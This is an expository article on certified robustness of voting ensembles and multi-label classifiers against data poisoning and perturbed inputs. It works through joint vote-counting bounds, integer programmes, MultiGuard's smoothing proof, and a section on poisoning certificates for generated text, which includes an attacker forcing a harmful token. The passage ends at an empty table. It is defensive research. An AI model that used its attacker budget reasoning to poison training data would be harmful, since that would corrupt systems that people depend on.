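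PatchDEMUX makes this argument for every image. For each true label that fails, it records the mask positions involved in a wrong answer. It then counts how many labels fail at each position and takes the largest count. Write $x_i(\ell) = 1$ if a patch at location $\ell$ might remove true label $i$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\max_{\ell} \sum_i x_i(\ell) \;\le\; \sum_i \max_{\ell} x_i(\ell).$$

The left side is the largest number of labels that might be lost to a patch in one place. The right side is the number lost when each label is tested separately, as though the attacker could use a different patch for each one. The two are equal only if there is a single location where a patch might cause the loss of every label that fails its separate test.

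Using a single location added about three points of certified average precision on COCO and about one on VOC. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the method helps most when the separate bounds are weak, which makes sense because it can only recover labels that could not be certified separately.

Even these improved figures are somewhat pessimistic, because they combine the worst patch location for false negatives with the worst for false positives, and the two may differ. The certified average precision on COCO was 44.9%, compared with 46.0% against an attacker who places the patch only to cause false negatives and 49.5% against one who wants only false positives. Using the same location for both counts would therefore probably add about a percentage point at most.

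With this improvement, the defender knows how many labels are safe but no longer knows which ones. Jacob and colleagues mention this as a weakness in their 2024 paper.

### A place in the top k

When the classifier always outputs $k$ labels, a label's fate depends on its rivals as well as its own votes. To remove a label from the top $k$, an attacker has to lift at least $k$ other labels to its level or above, counting a tie as a loss for the label. As in the ordinary partition certificate, $e$ poisoned examples can reduce the label's lead over any one rival by at most $2e$. The label therefore keeps its place if its lead over its $k$-th strongest rival is more than $2e$:

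$$v_i - v_{(k)} > 2e.$$

Here $v_i$ is the label's vote count and $v_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th highest vote count among competing labels. The defender doesn't have to certify absent labels in this setting, because the number of true labels in the output determines the number of wrong ones.

The two closest published certificates, MultiGuard and PORE, are both compared with baselines built from single-label certificates. To compare MultiGuard with an earlier method for noisy inputs, Jia and colleagues calculated, for each true label, the largest perturbation under which it provably stays in the top $k$. The certified overlap at a given perturbation size is the number of true labels whose limit exceeds that size. For PORE's baseline, Jia and colleagues extended the bagging certificate to recommendations by treating each user as a test input and each item as a label. Because that certificate assumes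 one predicted label per base model, each base recommender could suggest only one item.

In the 100-model example, suppose the ensemble outputs three labels, so $k = 3$. The rivals of $a$ are $b$, $w$ and $x$, in that order, and those of $b$ are $a$, $w$ and $x$.

| True label | Votes | Third-strongest rival | Lead | Certified budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 50 | $x$, with 6 votes | 44 | 21 |
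| $b$ | 30 | $x$, with 6 votes | 24 | 11 |

Certifying each label separately gives a certified overlap of 2 for budgets up to 11, 1 from 12 to 21, and 0 from 22 onwards.

### Votes spent more than once

The budget of 21 for $a$ is too low because the test allows for an impossible attack at a budget of 22. This attack takes 22 votes from $a$, which leaves 28, and gives 22 votes to each of the three rivals. Now $b$ has 52, $w$ has 30 and $x$ has 28, so $a$ has lost its place. But with the six votes for $y$ and $z$, this adds up to 144 votes from 100 models, because the test counts the same 22 votes once for each rival.

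Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem for patches in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*. Their classifier takes overlapping partial views of an image, and each view votes for one label. In one example, a picture of a panda gets 9 votes for "panda", 4 for "dog" and 4 for "cat". A patch covers three of the views that voted "panda", which leaves "panda" with 6 secure votes. Comparing each rival with "panda" separately can't rule out "panda" dropping to third place, because either rival could reach 7. But the attacker controls only three votes and would need four to raise both rivals to 6, so "panda" stays in the top two.

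With 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet, the separate comparisons credit the attacker with 999 times as many votes as the patch controls. For patches 96 pixels wide, an older method that uses these comparisons had a certified accuracy of zero, while the method of Zhou and colleagues reached up to 57.3%. Separate comparisons can therefore lose most of a guarantee even with only one true label to protect.

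The same problem also arises across several true labels. The test for $a$ assumes that the attacker takes votes from $a$, while the test for $b$ assumes that the attacker takes them from $b$. Both tests fail at a budget of 22, so the certified overlap is zero, even though no attack of that size can remove both labels. Since $a$ keeps at least 28 votes, removing both would require three of the other labels to have at least 28 votes each, or 84 in total. But $w$, $x$ and $y$ start with 18 and can gain at most 22. Jia and colleagues give the same intuition for MultiGuard, that pushing one particular label out of the output is easier than pushing out two.

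Separate tests aren't always loose, however. In the yes/no version, the counts at a budget of 14 allowed the attacker to remove $b$ and add both $w$ and $x$. This is impossible with one vote per model, because $w$ needs 12 more votes to reach the threshold and $x$ needs 14. But if a poisoned model could vote for any number of labels, the attacker could poison 11 models that voted for $b$ and 3 that voted for $a$, and make all 14 vote for both $w$ and $x$. That would leave $b$ with 19 votes and give $w$ 22 and $x$ 20, so the worst case for each label would happen at once and the bound would be exact. A joint bound can therefore improve a lot on separate tests when each model casts few votes, but may not improve on them at all when a poisoned model can vote for every label.

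Certification against poisoning also can't rely on trying every attack. PatchDEMUX has to compare only 36 mask positions, but there are about $10^{15}$ ways to choose which 12 of 100 base models to poison, before counting the ways those models could vote. Certification can instead work with the vote totals, as Zhou and colleagues do for a single label.

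## Counting the votes one attack can move

A corrupted base model has a fixed number of votes, so an attacker who uses them to raise one label has fewer left for the others. The bound derived here relies on this limit and doesn't come from a published paper. It needs only the vote totals and a ranking condition. At least $r$ true labels stay in a $k$-label output if the $r$-th strongest true label has more votes than the $(k-r+1)$-th strongest other label after every attack.

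### Votes added to the other labels

In a partition ensemble where each base model votes for $k'$ different labels, inserting or deleting a training example affects only one model, so an attacker with budget $e$ controls at most $e$ models. To push the overlap below $r$, the attacker must make $s = k-r+1$ other labels match the $r$-th strongest true label in votes at the same time.

Let $W$ be the sum of the $s$ largest clean vote counts among the other labels. Any group of $s$ other labels then starts with at most $W$ votes. A corrupted model votes for each label at most once, so it adds at most $\min(k',s)$ votes to the group. After the attack the group has at most $W + e\min(k',s)$ votes, and its weakest member cannot have more than the average:

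$$o_s \le \frac{W + e\min(k',s)}{s}.$$

No true label loses more than $e$ votes. If the $r$-th strongest true label has $v_r$ votes on clean data, then $t_r \ge v_r - e$, and the overlap stays at $r$ or more whenever

$$v_r - e > \frac{W + e\min(k',s)}{s}.$$

In the 100-model example, each model casts one vote and the ensemble outputs three labels. The true labels $a$ and $b$ have 50 and 30 votes, and the other labels $w$, $x$, $y$ and $z$ have 8, 6, 4 and 2. To remove both true labels, the attacker has to get three other labels into the output, and the strongest three start with 18 votes in total. At a budget of 32, $a$ keeps at least 18 votes while the three others share at most 50, so the weakest of them has at most 16 and $a$ stays in the output. At a budget of 33, $a$ may fall to 17 and the three others may reach 17 each, so the bound no longer guarantees that the output includes a true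 label.

The ranking condition with separate bounds fails at a much smaller budget. It assumes the third-strongest other label can gain all $e$ votes, so it requires $50 - e > 4 + e$, which holds up to a budget of 22. Certifying $a$ on its own gave 21, because that test also counted $b$ among its rivals. Breaking an overlap of two requires only two other labels to rise. The separate bounds certify this overlap up to a budget of 11, and the joint bound, $30 - e > (14+e)/2$, certifies it up to 15.

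The same arithmetic applies to the first round of Rezaei and colleagues' Run-Off Election method, where an attacker has to move two rivals above the winner at once.

When the ensemble outputs more labels, an attacker has to spread votes across more rivals to push a true label out. Suppose all 100 models vote for one true label and the ensemble outputs ten labels. If the attacker corrupts 90 models, the true label keeps 10 votes, while the other 90 split evenly among ten rivals give each only 9, so the true label stays in the output. A single-label certificate can cover at most half the models, whereas this one covers 90 of 100. Its guarantee is weaker, though, because the true label only has to be somewhere among the ten.

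The joint bound's advantage shrinks when each base model casts more votes. If each model in the running example voted for three labels, one corrupted model could raise $w$, $x$ and $y$ together. The joint bound gives no advantage when $r = k$, because only one other label has to rise.

Averaging can also give too high a bound if one of the other labels is already strong. Suppose three of them have 40, 6 and 4 votes, and the attacker can add ten votes. The average over all three is then 20. But the attacker doesn't need to add votes to the label with 40, and ten votes can raise the other two only to 10 each, which is the average over those two. The defender should therefore compute the bound for every group size, from the weakest of the $s$ labels alone to all $s$ together, and use the smallest result. This result is never worse than the separate bound, because the separate bound is the one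 for the weakest label alone.

### Votes taken from the true labels

The figure of 32 is still too low. At a budget of 33, the bound allows the attacker to take 33 votes from $a$, leaving $a$ with 17 votes, but $b$ still has 30. To remove both true labels, the attacker must lower both vote counts, and no model voted for both.

The attacker's removals can be counted in the same way as the additions. If the image has $d$ true labels, then $q = d-r+1$ of them must end up with at most $t_r$ votes. Let $S$ be the sum of the $q$ smallest clean vote counts among the true labels. An attack removes at most $e\min(k',q)$ votes from any group of $q$ labels, so those labels keep at least $S - e\min(k',q)$ between them. The strongest of them has at least the average:

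$$t_r \ge \frac{S - e\min(k',q)}{q}.$$

The defender can use the larger of this lower bound and $v_r - e$. Votes are whole numbers, so the defender can also round the lower bound up and the upper bound on $o_s$ down.

In the example, $a$ and $b$ have 80 votes together. At a budget of 41 they keep at least 39, so one of them has at least 20. The three strongest other labels have at most 59 together, so the weakest of them has at most 19, and the ensemble still predicts at least one true label. A budget of 42 is enough to remove both. The attacker takes 31 votes from $a$ and 11 from $b$, leaving each with 19. It gives 12 to $w$, 14 to $x$ and 16 to $y$, bringing each to 20. The ensemble then outputs $w$, $x$ and $y$.

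For an overlap of two, counting removals jointly doesn't help, because the attacker only has to take votes from $b$. The bound of 15 is already exact, because with 16 corrupted models the attacker can reduce $b$ to 14 votes and raise $w$ and $x$ to 15 each, which changes the output to $a$, $w$ and $x$.

The table gives the largest budget at which each method certifies the stated overlap.

| Votes the method counts jointly | Overlap of 2 | Overlap of 1 |
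|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 22 |
| Removed votes only | 11 | 23 |
| Added votes only | 15 | 32 |
| Removed and added votes | 15 | 41 |

Counting the removed votes jointly gains one unit of budget on its own, but nine when combined with the other count. This is because lowering the votes for both true labels is hard for the attacker only if they can't also easily raise three other labels to the same level.

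### The exact problem

With one vote per model, the totals contain everything that matters. With several, the answer also depends on which votes came from the same model. Suppose 100 base models each vote for two labels, and the ensemble outputs two. The true labels $a$ and $b$ have 50 votes each, $w$ and $x$ have 30 each, and $y$ and $z$ have 20 each. Many sets of ballots produce these totals, including these two:

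| Ensemble | Ballots | Corrupted models needed to remove both true labels |
|---|---|---|
| One | 50 for $a$ and $b$; 30 for $w$ and $x$; 20 for $y$ and $z$ | 10 |
| Two | 30 for $a$ and $w$; 20 for $a$ and $y$; 30 for $b$ and $x$; 20 for $b$ and $z$ | 14 |

In ensemble one, switching ten models from $a$ and $b$ to $w$ and $x$ leaves all four labels with 40 votes, and a tie counts as a loss. In ensemble two, no model votes for both true labels, so each corrupted model can take a vote from only one of them. Thirteen corrupted models leave $a$ and $b$ with at least 87 votes between them, so one of the two has at least 44, while $w$ and $x$ can reach only 43. Both ensembles have the same vote totals, so a bound based on totals certifies an overlap of one up to a budget of 9 for both.

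An exact certificate has to search over the models the attacker might corrupt and the new votes those models might cast. This search can be written as an integer programme, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let $G$ be the number of base models, and let $f_{gl}$ be 1 if model $g$ votes for label $l$ on clean data and 0 otherwise. The attacker's problem is then

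$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \sum_{l \in L} y_l \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_g c_g \le e, \qquad \sum_l y_l = k, \\
& v_l = \sum_g (1-c_g)\, f_{gl} + n_l, \\
& 0 \le n_l \le \sum_g c_g, \qquad \sum_l n_l = k' \sum_g c_g, \\
& \tau - G(1-y_l) \le v_l \le \tau + G\,y_l .
\end{aligned}
$$

The variable $c_g$ is 1 if the attacker corrupts model $g$, and $n_l$ is the number of new votes that corrupted models give to label $l$. Label $l$ has $v_l$ votes after the attack, and $y_l$ is 1 if the ensemble outputs it. All of these are whole numbers. The last line enforces the ranking with a cut-off $\tau$. A label in the output must have at least $\tau$ votes and a label outside it at most $\tau$, which lets the attacker decide ties. The minimum is the number of true labels that the ensemble still predicts under the worst attack.

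The programme doesn't need to record which corrupted model casts which new vote, because if no label gets more new votes than there are corrupted models, the attacker can always divide the votes so that each model predicts $k'$ different labels.

Solving the programme exactly can be difficult. Suppose the attack succeeds exactly when every true label loses at least one vote. The attacker then needs $e$ models whose votes together include every true label. Finding them is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. The problem is probably much easier for a photograph with three true labels.

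The defender can save time by solving a relaxation, which drops some of the constraints. For example, it might let $c_g$ and $y_l$ take any value between 0 and 1, as if the attacker could corrupt half a model. The relaxation allows every real attack and some impossible ones, so the minimum can only stay the same or fall. If the relaxed minimum is 1.3, the classifier still predicts at least two true labels under any real attack, because the number of labels must be whole. Stopping the solver early is also safe if the defender uses the lower bound the solver has proved so far. The best attack found so far gives no guarantee, because a better one may exist.

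Letting every variable in this programme be fractional keeps the bound valid but can make it weak. In the running example, the minimum before any attack is 0.16, which rounds up to one, although the clean output contains both true labels. The relaxation certifies an overlap of one only up to a budget of 15, which is worse than the separate bounds. This is partly because the constant $G$ in the last line is much larger than the vote gaps that occur, and a smaller constant would help. The vote-counting bound is also a relaxation, since it ignores which votes came from the same model, but it loses nothing in this example.

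### One attack on many predictions

Published work has applied the same reasoning to groups of predictions. A collective certificate gives the number of predictions guaranteed to survive a single attack on all of them. As with the single patch location in PatchDEMUX, this number is at least as large as the number of predictions certified separately.

The two can be equal. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, describe the common case in which each separate certificate is only a maximum size of perturbation. A single perturbation of the full budget then exceeds all the smaller limits at once, so considering the predictions together gains nothing. The separate certificates for $a$ and $b$ in the running example, 21 and 11, are also only maximum sizes, so deriving the joint figure of 41 requires going back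 to the votes.

A collective certificate must therefore account for how each attack uses up the attacker's budget. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2021) does this using location. It studies graph neural networks, which might classify each scientific paper in a citation network from its own features and those of papers up to two links away. An attacker who changes features in one part of the network cannot affect predictions far away, so they must divide their budget between regions. An integer programme finds the division that endangers the most predictions. A relaxation of this programme took an average of 0.29 seconds on Citeseer, a network of 2,110 papers.

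On that network, the average certified number of deleted features rose from 7.18 to 351.73. This average gives a lot of weight to the few papers that remain certified at very large budgets. The improvement was more modest on Cora-ML, another citation network, where the attacker could delete both features and links. Separate certificates could cover half of the papers against at most 6 deleted features, while the collective certificate could cover half against up to 39.

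The 2022 paper extends this to models in which every prediction depends on the whole input, but more on some parts than others. Its method adds different amounts of random noise to different parts of the input, so each prediction's certificate specifies where that prediction is most sensitive. Both methods concern attackers who change the input but not the training data.

*Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) certifies groups of test inputs together against poisoned training data. Its classifier finds all training examples within a fixed distance of the input and outputs the most common label among them. Each of these examples therefore has one fixed vote, its own label.

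The proof groups test inputs that have different predicted labels. Deleting a training example labelled "3" removes a vote from the input predicted to be a 3, but not from the one predicted to be a 7, so the attacker has to divide $e$ deletions among all the inputs in the group. The proof does not divide additions this way, so it lets every input's strongest rival label gain $e$ votes.

For example, suppose three such inputs each have a lead of 150 votes, and the attacker can modify 100 training examples. The attacker can make any one of the predictions fail, because 100 additions and 100 deletions can overcome a lead of up to 200. But making all three fail would take 50 deletions for each prediction on top of the 100 additions. The attacker has only 100 deletions, enough for two predictions, so at least one survives.

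On MNIST with 1,000 poisoned training examples, joint certification raised certified accuracy by 15.1 percentage points. Each group contains at most one input per predicted label, so the choice of groups matters. Jia and colleagues first set aside the inputs that are certain to pass or fail in any group, because these would take places from inputs that could benefit from grouping.

The argument doesn't apply to the better-known version of the method, which always uses a fixed number of nearest neighbours. In that version, a new example close to the input replaces an old neighbour, so adding examples can also remove votes, and the attacker no longer has to share the removals.

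### Collective certificates for voting ensembles

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, use the same kind of ensemble as the label-set bound. They use an integer programme over which training examples to modify to find the maximum number of predictions on a whole test set that one poisoned training set can change. The attacker controls every base model whose training subset contains a modified example, and a prediction changes if another class overtakes the original one. Subtracting the maximum from the total number of predictions gives the certified number of stable predictions.

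They describe the result as tight, which is true if one knows only the subsets and the votes and assumes that a single bad example gives full control of a model. Knowing how the models train could still improve the result.

Chen and colleagues say the problem is NP-hard, but their proof only rewrites it as a binary integer programme, which can also be done with easy problems. They also observe that no prediction is safe if an attacker can reach more than half of the models. In ordinary bagging, where the random subsets overlap, finding the fewest training examples that reach that many models is a hard covering problem, so their claim is plausible in that case.

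When the subsets are chosen with hash functions, each training example affects only a limited number of models. The programme can then have one yes/no attack variable per model instead of one per training example. With 50,000 examples and 100 models, this reduces the number of these variables from 50,000 to 100.

Even this is too slow for large test sets, so Chen and colleagues split the predictions into small groups and solve each group as if the attacker could use the full budget on it. The sum of the results overestimates what the attacker can do, so the guarantee remains valid. With one prediction per group, the method gives the same result as the separate certificates.

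The table shows how many of 10,000 predictions provably stay the same. Bank and Electricity are two-class data sets. In every row, the subsets partition the training data, and an edited example counts twice toward the budget.

| Data | Base models | Budget | Separate certificates | One programme | Small groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 20 | 1 | 9,599 | 9,718 | not needed |
| Bank | 20 | 5 | 4,686 | 4,930 | not needed |
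| Electricity | 20 | 1 | 9,858 | 9,915 | not needed |
| Electricity | 20 | 4 | 9,461 | 9,608 | not needed |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 5 | 7,685 | 7,744 | 8,137 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 25 | 2,593 | 2,598 | 2,987 |

On Bank, the number of predictions that might change fell by 30% at a budget of 1 but by only 5% at a budget of 5. Chen and colleagues explain that a larger budget gives the attacker many more attacks to choose from, so one of them is likely to change most of the vulnerable predictions at once.

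On CIFAR-10, the small groups did better than the single programme because the solver had two seconds per test input and could prove only a loose bound for the single programme in that time. The single programme would be at least as good if solved completely.

### Labels that compete for places

Replacing many test inputs with many labels of one input mostly helps the defender. A corrupted model votes separately on each test input and can choose the most harmful class every time, so the attacker's only trade-off between inputs is which models to corrupt. With many labels of one input, the attacker must also choose which labels get the new votes. For example, a model that may name only one label cannot add votes to both $w$ and $x$.

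Sharing only the choice of corrupted models, as in Chen and colleagues' programme, corresponds to counting removed votes jointly. In the running example, this raises the certified budget for an overlap of one from 22 to 23. Nearly all of the remaining gain, from 23 to 41, requires the limit on new votes.

The limited number of places in the output adds another constraint. A true label that loses votes stays in a $k$-label output until enough other labels have overtaken it, and one other label cannot take the places of two true ones. The integer programme for labels therefore needs the common cut-off $\tau$. Chen and colleagues can instead check each prediction in a test set against its own rivals, because the predictions are decided separately and each changes as soon as one rival overtakes it.

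These differences disappear as $k'$ grows. If a corrupted model can vote for all the labels the attacker wants to raise, the attacker no longer has to choose among those labels. The choice of which models to corrupt still matters, as in ensemble two above, where no ballot contained both true labels.

### Generated text

Poisoning certificates for language models also have to cover several outputs together, because a language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, split the fine-tuning data into parts, train a model on each, and let the models vote on every token.

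Within a single response, they certify each token position separately and take the smallest certificate. Sharing the attacker's budget between positions wouldn't improve this bound, because the attacker succeeds by changing any one token and so does best by putting the whole budget into the weakest position. If the first three tokens have certificates of 8, 3 and 6, the certificate for all three together is 3. A joint bound can help only when the attacker has to achieve several things together.

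One such case arises when the attacker wants a particular harmful token to win and must therefore bring all the leading tokens below it. Suppose 20 models give two leading tokens 9 and 7 votes, another token 3, and the harmful token 1. With five corrupted models, the harmful token can overtake either leader alone, but not both. It would have 6 votes, so the attacker would have to remove four votes from the first leader and two from the second, which is one more than five models can supply. The attacker therefore needs six corrupted models. Ghitu and Wicker call their algorithm for this count Targeted Partition Aggregation.

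They tested it on a model that chooses among 150 software tools. With 50,000 training examples split into 500 parts, the median certificate against choosing a wrong tool was 249 changed examples, or 0.5% of the data. The ensemble chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% without fine-tuning. Running all 500 models one after another on one graphics processor took 150 seconds, while a single model takes 0.3 seconds.

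Ghitu and Wicker share one budget across several prompts or turns of a conversation, using an integer programme adapted from Chen and colleagues. They tested this on batches of 100 prompts, with 20 models trained on data about which responses people prefer. The table shows the share of prompts whose first token provably stays the same for one of their three language models, Gemma2-2B.

| Budget | Separate certificates | Shared budget | Run-Off Election |
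|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.3% | 88.4% | 100.0% |
| 5 | 45.2% | 54.4% | 90.6% |
| 9 | 9.6% | 9.4% | 42.4% |

Changing the voting rule helped much more than sharing the budget. The small drop at a budget of 9 is odd, because a fully solved joint bound cannot be worse than separate certificates for the same prompts. Different test prompts or an unfinished optimisation could explain it.

The reported gains against a chosen harmful first token are far larger. At a budget of 9, the certified share for the same model rose from 26.2% to 95.5%. This result needs checking because the printed programme maximises the number of prompts the attacker can change, while the accompanying theorem uses the same quantity as the number that remain safe. The printed conditions also exclude models that do not yet vote for the harmful token, whereas the proof's explanation excludes those that already do. The size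 of the gain is also surprising, since a corrupted model can vote for the harmful token on every prompt, and sharing the budget only restricts which nine of the 20 models the attacker may corrupt.

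## Joint bounds for noisy inputs: MultiGuard

MultiGuard, which Jia and colleagues published in 2022, was by their account the first certified defence for multi-label classifiers. It covers attackers who perturb the test input, for example by slightly changing a photograph's pixels, but not those who poison the training data. Its proof is still relevant to poisoning because it bounds how much one attack can change several labels at once.

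MultiGuard takes votes from many noisy copies of the input, while a partition ensemble takes them from many base models. A poisoned example affects only one base model, but a perturbation to the input changes every noisy copy a little, so the proof has to bound how much a small change to all the copies can alter the vote.

### Randomised smoothing

The underlying technique is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the first tight guarantee for it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The technique starts with an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, which can be any neural network. The smoothed classifier runs the base classifier on many copies of the input, each with random Gaussian noise added, and outputs the most common class.

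An attacker can often change the base classifier's answer for a single image by perturbing it slightly. Changing the majority answer over all noisy copies of the image is harder because, as *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts it, "a small shift cannot change a distribution much". Most noisy copies of the attacked image could also have come from the clean one.

In MultiGuard, the base classifier predicts $k'$ labels for each noisy copy of the input. A label's probability is therefore the share of noisy copies for which it is predicted, rather than the share of base models that predict it. MultiGuard outputs the $k$ labels with the highest probabilities. The joint bounds depend on the fact that the probabilities of all labels add up to $k'$, since every copy gets exactly $k'$ labels.

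The certificate covers every perturbation of size up to $R$, where size is the Euclidean length of the vector of pixel changes and pixel values run from 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation of size 1 could change one pixel by 255, 100 pixels by 25 or 1,000 pixels by 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. On ImageNet, their smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% at a size of 0.5 and 12% at a size of 3.

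### The worst case for one label

The proof uses the label probabilities on the clean input to bound the label probabilities after any possible perturbation, because there are infinitely many perturbations and nobody can compute the probabilities for each one.

It does this with the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. Suppose the base classifier predicts a label for a share $p$ of the noisy copies. Of all the classifiers that do so, the lemma identifies the one that a given perturbation hurts most. The perturbation makes some noisy images less likely and others more likely. The worst classifier predicts the label only for the images whose likelihood falls by the largest factor, which together make up the share $p$. With Gaussian noise, these images all lie on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation, which shifts the noise away from them.

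For a perturbation of size $R$ and noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the label probability after the attack is therefore at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For example, let $p = 0.4$ and $R = \sigma$. Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.4)$ is about $-0.253$, subtracting 1 gives $-1.253$, and the label probability after the attack is at least 0.105. Replacing the minus sign with a plus gives an upper bound, so a label probability of 0.05 can rise to at most 0.260.

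Simple vote counting would give a much weaker guarantee. When the attack shifts the noise by one standard deviation, one can pair the noisy copies before and after the attack so that about 62% of the pairs are identical. If the remaining 38% counted as corrupted votes, a label with a probability of 0.4 would be guaranteed a probability of only 0.02 after the attack. The lemma gives a stronger bound because it uses how likely each image is before and after the attack, and few images go from very likely to impossible.

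For a single-label classifier, the winning class keeps its place if its lower bound stays above the runner-up's upper bound. With clean probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, this holds for all perturbations smaller than

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right).$$

Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger size can be guaranteed from the two probabilities alone. For any larger perturbation, some base classifier has the same probabilities on the clean input but gives the wrong answer after the attack.

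### Two labels competing for the same images

Now suppose an image has two true labels, $a$ and $b$. The base classifier predicts one label per noisy copy, so $k' = 1$, and it predicts $a$ and $b$ with probability 0.4 each. The size of the perturbation is again one noise standard deviation. When the labels are bounded separately, each keeps a probability of at least 0.105.

But these two worst cases can't happen together. In the worst case for $a$, the classifier predicts $a$ for exactly the 40% of noisy images that lose the most likelihood. In the worst case for $b$, it predicts $b$ for the same images. A classifier that outputs one label per image can't do both. The two labels need different images, and together they need 80% of them. Even if these are the worst 80%, they still have a combined probability of

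$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.8) - 1\right) \approx 0.437$$

after the attack. The stronger of the two labels has at least half of this, about 0.219, which is more than twice the separate bound.

The standard Neyman-Pearson lemma handles one yes/no question at a time, such as whether the classifier predicts $a$. Jia and colleagues prove a version for groups of labels. For each noisy image, one counts how many labels from the group the base classifier predicts. The count is at most $k'$, so dividing it by $k'$ gives a number between 0 and 1, and the lemma's argument works for such a number just as it does for a yes/no answer. If a group of $u$ labels has clean probabilities that add up to $P$, the strongest label in the group has a probability after the attack of at least

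$$\frac{k'}{u}\,\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{P}{k'}\right) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right),$$

because the maximum is at least the average. In the same way, the weakest label in a group of $v$ labels with total probability $Q$ rises to at most

$$\frac{k'}{v}\,\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{Q}{k'}\right) + \frac{R}{\sigma}\right).$$

With $k' = 2$, the classifier could predict both $a$ and $b$ for the same 40% of images, and the formula for the pair gives 0.105 again. In general, a joint bound can improve on the separate ones only if the group has more than $k'$ labels, because a classifier can predict up to $k'$ labels for every image in the worst region. The paper doesn't mention this condition, but it follows from the formulas.

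### The theorem

MultiGuard applies these bounds to the ranking condition, which requires the $r$-th strongest true label to stay ahead of the $(k-r+1)$-th strongest other label. In the notation used here, the theorem certifies an overlap of $r$ against every perturbation of size at most $R$ if

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\max\left\{\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p}_{r}) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right),\ \max_{1 \le u \le d-r+1} \frac{k'}{u}\,\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{A_u}{k'}\right) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right)\right\} \\
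>\ &\min\left\{\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\overline{q}_{s}) + \frac{R}{\sigma}\right),\ \min_{1 \le v \le s} \frac{k'}{v}\,\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{B_v}{k'}\right) + \frac{R}{\sigma}\right)\right\}.
\end{aligned}
$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $k'$, $k$ | number of labels that the base classifier predicts per noisy copy, and number that MultiGuard outputs |
| $d$ | number of true labels |
| $s$ | $k - r + 1$, the number of other labels the attacker must get into the output |
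| $\underline{p}_r$ | lower bound on the clean probability of the $r$-th strongest true label |
| $\overline{q}_s$ | upper bound on the clean probability of the $s$-th strongest other label |
| $A_u$ | sum of the lower bounds for the true labels ranked $r$ to $r+u-1$ |
| $B_v$ | sum of the upper bounds for the other labels ranked $s-v+1$ to $s$ |

The first term on each side is the separate bound, and the second is the joint bound over groups of every size. The condition uses whichever is better. It needs lower and upper bounds on the clean probabilities because MultiGuard estimates them from a finite number of noisy copies. If the upper bounds for the other labels add up to too much, MultiGuard replaces $B_v$ with $k'$ minus the sum of the lower bounds for all true labels, since the probabilities of all labels together can't exceed $k'$. (The proof in the paper's appendix prints "max" for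 the last "min" in two places, but its derivation supports "min".)

Suppose in this example that MultiGuard outputs three labels, and that the other labels $w$, $x$ and $y$ have clean probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. To remove both true labels, the attacker must get all three of these into the output. At $R = \sigma$, the separate bounds certify nothing, because under them the stronger true label could fall to 0.105 and the weakest of the other three could rise to 0.260. Under the joint bounds, the stronger true label has a probability of at least 0.219. The combined probability of the other three rises from 0.2 to at most 0.563, so the weakest has at most 0.188. At least one true label therefore stays in the output.

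| Joint bounds used | Largest perturbation with a certified overlap of 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70σ |
| Other labels only | 0.77σ |
| True labels only | 0.92σ |
| Both | 1.09σ |

Using both joint bounds extends the guarantee by more than half. For these numbers, the result can't be improved without more information about the base classifier, because some classifier with exactly these five label probabilities loses both true labels as soon as the perturbation slightly exceeds 1.09σ. The paper doesn't prove that the theorem is tight in general.

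### Results on VOC 2007

Jia and colleagues compared MultiGuard with a certificate for one label's place in the top $k$, from Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*. That method assumes that the base classifier predicts one class per noisy copy. It certifies that a label with probability $p$ stays in the top $k$ if

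$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right) > \min_{1 \le t \le k} \frac{1}{t}\,\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(P_t) + \frac{R}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $P_t$ is the total probability of the $t$ weakest among the label's $k$ strongest rivals. So it already limits how far several rivals can rise together, and the 2019 paper proves it tight for one label under mild conditions on the probabilities. On ImageNet, it certified that the correct class stayed first for 46.6% of images, in the top three for 57.8% and in the top five for 62.8%, against perturbations smaller than 0.5.

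For an image with several true labels, applying the top-$k$ certificate to each label separately has two weaknesses. It counts the other true labels as rivals, and it can't guarantee that at least one of two labels is still predicted unless it can guarantee a specific one. In the example above, it certifies both $a$ and $b$ up to 0.70σ and neither beyond that. MultiGuard also certifies both up to 0.70σ, but it guarantees at least one of them up to 1.09σ.

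The main experiment used 500 random images from the 4,952 test images of VOC 2007. Jia and colleagues trained the base classifier on noisy images and made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The base classifier predicted one label per copy, and MultiGuard output three labels per image. The table gives the certified results at a perturbation size of 0.5, which equals one noise standard deviation, as in the example.

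| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
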